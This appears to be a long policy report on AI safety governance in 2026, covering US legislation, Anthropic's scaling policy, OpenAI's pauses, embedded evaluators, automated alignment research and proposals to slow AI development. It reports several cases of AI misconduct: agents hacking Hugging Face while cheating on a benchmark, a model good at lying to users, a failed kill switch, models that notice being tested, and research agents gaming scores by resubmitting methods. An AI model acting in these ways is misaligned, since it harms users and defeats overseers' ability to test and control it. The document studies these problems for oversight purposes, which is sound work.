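A middle course is to write the laws early and pass them when a shock makes it possible. The podcast host Wiblin expects the days and weeks after the next serious incident to be among the most important in AI policy, and thinks the willingness to act could predictably become 10 or 100 times greater. He wants some people to draft good legislation now, while they have time to think. This approach avoids using political capital on a law that can't pass yet, but it depends on an incident occurring that is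 shocking enough to change minds and mild enough to recover from.

### Congress after the 2026 elections

The United States matters most because most leading developers are American and its government can cut off other countries' testers. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

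Members of both parties have bills ready. The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and keep assessing their models for safety. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors and to keep stricter state laws in force. Obernolte hasn't agreed to her changes. Other bills would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, or would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists.

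Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that there is no agreement yet on which of these ideas belong in a final law. The larger obstacle is President Trump, who prefers what he calls "self-policing". The accord he signed with six technology executives in September is voluntary.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat votes in favour, four Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin thinks that is probably achievable for an AI bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives would have to defy a president of their own party. He expects that to be very hard at today's level of concern, unless Congress weakens the rules until they do little good.

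Congress can still pass some measures that the president opposes. It could attach them to bills he can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill, and Wiblin suggests using one of these bills to fund CAISI properly. Some narrower proposals might win enough Republican votes to override a veto, including whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and tighter controls on chip exports.

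Committees can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The request is not binding, but from January they will be able to summon executives who ignore it. Hearings could therefore provide some of the information a reporting law would, but only on subjects a committee thinks to ask about.

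The National Law Review warns that many of the proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, and Trump keeps his veto until January 2029. If a strong federal law has to wait for his successor, it may well come too late if transformative AI arrives as soon as some people expect. A new law would also need months or years to take effect.

Until then, the states will probably set most of the binding rules. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Trump had asked the previous Congress to override state AI laws, but a Democratic Congress is unlikely to do so. He can still challenge these laws in court through the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, which the election left in place, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For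 Companies* (2026).

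## AI companies that adopted safety research directly

A few companies train the leading AI models, so once they adopt a safety method, it can reach most users of advanced AI before any textbook covers it or any law requires it. This route looks even faster than the one through governments, since a chief executive can change a product without waiting for legislation.

AI companies can adopt safety research quickly, as Anthropic did with its filters against misuse. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. By October 2024 its engineers were building those safeguards, according to the company's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). They planned to use classifiers that check a user's request and then score the model's answer as the model writes it, so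 they can stop a dangerous answer partway. Other classifiers would review conversations afterwards, perhaps with a cheap model passing anything suspicious to a more capable one.

Anthropic switched the safeguards on in May 2025, seven months after it described the plan and 20 months after it published the policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that some other companies have since built similar filters against biological weapons. New York City took about twice as long as Anthropic's 20 months to move its hiring law from bill to enforcement.

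Filters are probably an easy case, because engineers can put one around a finished model without changing the model's goals. Training a model not to scheme is harder. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI that stress-tested training meant to prevent scheming. The two organisations also found that models can increasingly favour what their graders prefer over what users ask for as reinforcement learning goes on. OpenAI could adopt a fix as soon as somebody found one, but that doesn't make finding one any easier.

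### How a safety framework works

Anthropic's policy was the first safety framework of its kind. The company promised to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, if a model reached a certain level of capability. The policy described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined. Anthropic hoped to define them once it better understood what such models could do. If it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, it promised to pause development and deployment.

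Anthropic hoped that its policy would make its staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy it. Both seem to have happened. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, and that 11 other companies had one by early 2026. The frameworks also became a basis for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. When California passed SB 53, two years after Anthropic's first policy, its lawmakers had a working example to copy, which came from a company instead of a standards body.

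Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

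### The pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause, mainly because of competition. The July text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet.

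Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cites a RAND report's finding that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund explain that the old pledge also gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt.

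Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It has kept its existing safeguards, and it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. It once committed to protecting more capable models against theft by state-level attackers, but now only recommends this to the industry.

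Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A report that called the risk unacceptable while justifying deployment would, they thought, get less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Williams and Freund never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, partly because the old policy had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they complain that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

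They are probably right about the honesty. But Anthropic's reasoning weakens the case for skipping stages. If competition prevents a company from keeping expensive promises, direct adoption will work for filters but not for a long delay, which is the safeguard people would most want if a model turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. That would require mature outside institutions, which direct adoption was supposed to make less urgent.

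The policy also changes quickly. July's version 3.4 was the ninth since 2023 and the fifth in less than five months. Some revisions added checks on management. Since April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance structure, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. Few regulators could revise a rule that often. Frequent revision is useful while everyone is still learning, but it also means a rule may not last once it becomes inconvenient.

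### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

One of the policy's current thresholds is AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years' progress in one would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because doubling the labour doesn't necessarily double the progress.

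Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version expressed less certainty. In it, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

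METR's November estimate doesn't settle the matter either, because its confidence interval extends well above and below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the evidence shows Anthropic has already crossed the line for "dramatic acceleration". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

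A similar problem had come up in February. On the 10th, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a higher one in version 3.0. It may have had good reasons for both decisions, but the same company wrote the rule, applied it and then changed it.

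Even if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the current threshold, its policy doesn't require it to stop. It would have to pursue ambitious security projects, log all its critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. It would also have to test its models' behaviour systematically and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026. Over the summer, its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In September, it paused training and some other work on its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident it had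 additional safeguards.

On September 20, an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for over two hours before engineers stopped it manually, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the model it had launched earlier that month. In internal tests, the update was adept at lying to users. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Fladgate calls the decision a rare case of a developer halting a release over safety.

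These decisions presumably delayed OpenAI and cost it money, and they show that a bad test result can stop a launch. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause and how much improvement it needed before resuming. A different chief executive might have released GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic is in much the same position, since it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. A pause that depends on current management's judgement doesn't pass the test of surviving a change of leader.

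It would come closer to passing if someone outside management could demand it. OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to have some of that power, because state attorneys general secured commitments about safety decisions when the company restructured. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising the intended oversight, and thinks it may lack the staff and access to do so. This is hard to check because much of the information is private.

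Courts may also constrain AI companies. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Management can't revise a court order as it can a company policy, but a lawsuit over past incidents comes after the harm has occurred.

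### A measurement that depends on the scoring

Outsiders need to know how capable a company's models are to check its claims, and even capability is hard to measure. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimates the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating by the model is scored.

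The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If a safety framework required extra safeguards at 40 hours, the choice of scoring rule would decide whether this model needed them. Running more tests wouldn't help much, because people first have to agree on what the tests should count. In a mature field, researchers would probably have debated this at conferences and settled on a convention. Publishing all three numbers may be reasonable until that happens, but a regulator can't easily enforce a threshold against a range that wide.

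### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while a company is still using it internally, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. Models may also notice when someone is testing them.

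When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he proposed giving outside evaluators permanent access to AI companies. Sam Altman also promised OpenAI's evaluators "employee-like access." Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun giving evaluators access, but on different terms.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions publicly, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers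 could publish, so the terms may have improved during the negotiations.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table shows the main arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Broad risk assessment by a team of six | Some information off limits; redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
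| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage; more limited access than METR |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and a test of monitoring | First phase covers one training run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks |
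| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but isn't on an approved list. This makes it harder for a worried employee to tell the evaluators about something they have missed.

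OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, thinks the company is quietly walking back Altman's promise. His role makes him well informed, but he is not neutral, because OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees.

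Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo did get some useful terms. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations good choices and is glad the programme exists, but thinks it falls short of what Altman pledged.

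Independence is another difficulty, because the companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the firm they examine. But Anthropic already runs a joint business group with Accenture and will also pay it directly for its evaluation work. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that nobody doing this job should have other significant business with the developer. Goodfire has a different potential conflict. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favour. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

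METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic is progressing began before the embedded programme, but it shows how much the public can learn from deep access, even though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is a safety reason. The redactions mean readers have to trust METR, much as investors trust an auditor, but without the agreed standards that make an audit easier to judge.

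Some evidence also suggests that outside review changes what companies publish. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version along lines the two had discussed. However, revising a report is easier than delaying a launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programme may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. None of the terms described above gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release.

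OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate. Competitors have the skill and the motive to find faults, but the agreement would cover only models already on sale, so it wouldn't catch problems that arise during development.

### Company money at the fairness conference

The record of the fairness conference casts some doubt on a possible defence of the academic route, which is that universities would supply the independence these arrangements lack. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) object that technology companies sponsored the conference and paid the salaries of many of its organisers. They think this funding steered the field towards technical fixes and away from confronting the companies over the harm their products do.

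Their main example is an audit of Pymetrics, a company that makes software for screening job applicants. A team at Northeastern University examined the system and published the results at the 2021 conference, after peer review. Pymetrics gave the team access to its source code, but it funded the work, and the researchers agreed to examine only criteria the company specified. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

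None of this proves that the audit was wrong. Young and colleagues point to medicine, where reviews have found that company-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor even when their methods are rigorous, partly because unfavourable results are less likely to be published. They also cite research showing that a large majority of AI ethics faculty at top American computer science departments had received money from big technology companies. If the AI safety field had spent ten years building conferences, it might well have ended up with the same sponsors.

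The terms of an audit may therefore matter more than whether the auditor works at a university. METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes and set its own priorities within OpenAI's training run, while the Northeastern team had accepted limits on what it could examine. Young and colleagues want the fairness conference to learn from medicine and manage conflicts of interest instead of just disclosing who paid. AI companies could already do some of this, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

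Academia still has one advantage over embedded evaluation, which is that critics can rely on public evidence. Young and colleagues published a harsh criticism of the fairness conference at the conference itself, using evidence that anyone could check. An embedded evaluator who criticised a developer as harshly would depend on evidence that the developer can redact.

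## Whether institution-building can speed up or AI development slow down

An institution on track to mature two years after transformative AI arrives could be ready in time if people built it two years sooner or if the AI arrived two years later. Funders can try to speed up a field with money and organisers, and AI systems might do some of the research. Companies and governments could slow AI development, and in 2026 several leading developers said they wanted to.

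### Paying for a field

Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked for fields that philanthropists had deliberately built. He worked for Open Philanthropy, which had begun funding research on AI risk, and he chose cases partly because they resembled that field. He concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work.

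Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up, and foundations paid for centres where they could work on them full-time. One of these, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser thinks that $10–20 million, spread over a decade or so, probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the money, but he can't be sure.

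In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Hospital ethics committees spread even faster. A 1983 survey found them in 4.3% of larger hospitals. A presidential commission published a model bill for setting them up, and by 1985, 60% of hospitals had one.

So adoption can take as little as two years once a field has something ready to adopt and an official body recommends it. But the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, opened in 1969, 15 years before most medical schools required a course in the subject. That is longer than fairness took to get a textbook and an enforced law, though getting most medical schools to require a course is also harder.

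Other successes took even longer. Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, started in Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and entered the mainstream of academic law in the 1980s. Neoliberalism went from a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 to the dominant economic outlook in Britain and America by 1980. Its policies also tended to benefit the rich people and companies who could pay to spread them, an advantage few fields can copy.

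Henry Manne, who organised much of the field of law and economics, may be the most useful precedent for building a field quickly. He ran short courses for people who already had influence, including law professors and judges, and by 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one. With five years, the AI safety field could run similar courses for regulators and legislative staff, instead of waiting for today's students to reach those jobs.

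Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that stayed small for decades, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology (roughly what Snodin calls atomically precise manufacturing). Their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and dismissed neighbouring scientists, who then shut them out. He isn't sure how much this mattered, because the central claims of both fields may be wrong. He investigated all the cases quickly except bioethics, and chose cases partly for the quality of the available histories. His report is good evidence that money can build a field, but it can't be used to estimate how many years a given sum saves.

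### Automated alignment researchers

Money can't quickly produce experienced researchers, but AI might do part of their job. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

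For each behaviour, four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could read each other's findings. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method.

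The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model whose score rose from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

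The top method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people averaging 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

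Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could keep revising. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and because the scores are noisy, it probably benefited a little from luck. The humans also may not have been the strongest in the field. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

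In another test, closer to real product development, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The improved version scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the same ten behaviours, so the scores don't mean that Sonnet did most of Anthropic's alignment work in that time.

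The bigger limitation is that every behaviour in the study already had a good test. Agents have no target to optimize for if nobody has noticed a failure yet. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, which makes each experiment slow, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Their agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

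*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse outcome that could occur even if no AI sabotages the research. On tasks where people can't easily tell good work from bad, agents could produce a convincing safety case with a serious mistake in it, and developers would then deploy the next model believing they had aligned it. If the paper is right, automated research makes independent evaluators more important and gives them far more to check.

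### What stays slow

A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a process. If a share p of the work goes s times faster, the total time falls to

(1 − p) + p/s

of the original. Suppose AI makes 40% of a nine-year process ten times faster. The total falls to 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of nine years, or about 5.8 years. Making that 40% instantaneous would save only another four months or so. To finish in three years, AI would have to speed up about 74% of the work tenfold.

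The 40% figure is only an illustration, but New York's hiring law suggests that the slow part can be large. Lawmaking took three and a half years, so even if everything before the bill had gone ten times faster, the whole process would still have taken about four years.

AI safety institutions are already partly built, so a speed-up now can shorten only the work that remains. If the 40% applies from the start of 2027, the six years to the end of 2032 shrink to 3.8, and an institution due in 2032 matures late in 2030. On the short-timelines curve from the earlier worked example, this raises its chance of maturing before transformative AI arrives from 35% to 50%. Applying the same cut to all three maturity dates raises the overall chance, with no lead time, from 44% to about 54%. These estimates are probably too high, because AI that speeds up safety research that much would presumably speed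 up AI development too.

People can also save time by overlapping steps, for instance by drafting a law while the research continues. But some steps are hard to compress:

- **Legislatures' calendars.** Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a giant tree-like creature who takes a whole day to say hello. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to bargain over it and vote, and the public needs time to object.
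- **Supervised training.** Trainee evaluators learn partly by getting things wrong on real projects while somebody experienced corrects them. AI tutors might help, but a trainee also has to learn when not to believe an AI, and it's hard to see how AI alone could teach that.
- **Trust between rival states.** Each side has to believe that the other is keeping its promises. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. From outside, a data centre training its own successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes.

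### Asking for a slowdown

The other approach is to slow AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down (text quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

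The signatories pointed to the same competitive pressure that had led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. Each company would lose by being the only one to slow down, which is the dilemma in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI responded cautiously to the letter, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as thezvi reports.

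By early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI had called on AI companies to coordinate. In a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

About a week later, Anthropic's chief executive called for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within six to 12 months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

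In 2023, Amodei had seen little point in a slowdown, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He wanted companies to keep training models, but to take enough time to make each one safe. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states.

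Rival companies gave Amodei less support than it might appear. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the full plan, and Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought companies already had a strong incentive to fix their models, since customers won't buy a dangerous product.

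### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic first suggested a coordinated pause. The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, restricts agreements between rivals to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pacing deal could look like such an agreement, and that existing protections for joint research only partly cover it. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver".

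The response to calls for an AI antitrust exemption was mostly hostile. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because both could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few large firms write the rules under the protection of an exemption.

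Several current and former officials also think existing law already allows companies to cooperate on safety. They are probably right about sharing information. According to a 2014 government statement, companies can usually share technical details of cyber threats without antitrust trouble. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates. So Anthropic can probably warn OpenAI about a new jailbreak, but it is much less clear whether the two could legally agree to delay their next models by six months.

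Antitrust specialists disagree about that harder case. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law protects such agreements because preventing a catastrophe helps competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety procedures that would have led to the delay.

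Legislation would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't making a deal with each other. But a law has to pass a legislature, which is why Amodei wanted companies to start voluntarily. His plan therefore faces either the antitrust problem or the wait for legislation, which is one of the hardest steps to speed up.

### Opposition in Washington and Beijing

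President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The charge had some basis, since Amodei also wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China.

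The New Indian Express says that building institutions faster and slowing AI development are conflicting aims, and cites a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, the leader pauses and the trailing country sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, greater fear of catastrophe in the trailing country stops the sprint, but cutting its supply of chips does not. If so, sharing evidence of accidents may do more for a slowdown than export controls. The hotline for AI incidents that America and China agreed to set up in September would be a small start. Export controls could still gain time if no agreement is possible.

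### From years to weeks

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) added numbers to his proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but outlines a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and regulators could block models whose safety hadn't kept pace with their capabilities, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

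Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, which would bring the total wait to 84 days.

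At 60 to 90 days each, the waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two Amodei wanted. The real delay would be shorter, because staff could use older AI to keep working on the next model during each wait. The proposed law would therefore provide roughly the delay needed if an agency is willing to extend the waits, but Anthropic's voluntary version would provide far too little.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but doubts that it would have teeth, since a reluctant company could easily write a risk report that meets the rules and reveals little. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that every relevant country joined. Others want a ban. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, replied to the essay that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according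 to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### The worked example with two more years

Suppose a slowdown does delay transformative AI by two years, while the chances of AI safety maturing in 2028, 2032 and 2036 stay as they were in the earlier example. An institution that matures in 2032 now has to beat an arrival date that used to fall in 2030, so we read each curve two years earlier. (For 2028, this means assuming that transformative AI would not have arrived by the end of 2026.) With no lead time, the short curve gives

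0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.60.

| Chance of being in time | Short curve | Longer curve |
|---|---|---|
| No lead time, original dates | 44% | 82% |
| No lead time, AI two years later | 60% | 88% |
| Two-year lead, original dates | 32% | 74% |
| Two-year lead, AI two years later | 44% | 82% |

A two-year delay in AI development exactly cancels a two-year lead time, and it helps most when timelines are short. On the still faster curve based on the November forecast from Lifland and colleagues, the delay raises the chance that institutions mature in time, with no lead time, from 20% to between 40% and 50%. Most of that gain comes from institutions that mature in 2028, so the slowdown would have to start almost immediately, since a delay that begins in 2029 would not affect AI that arrives in 2027.

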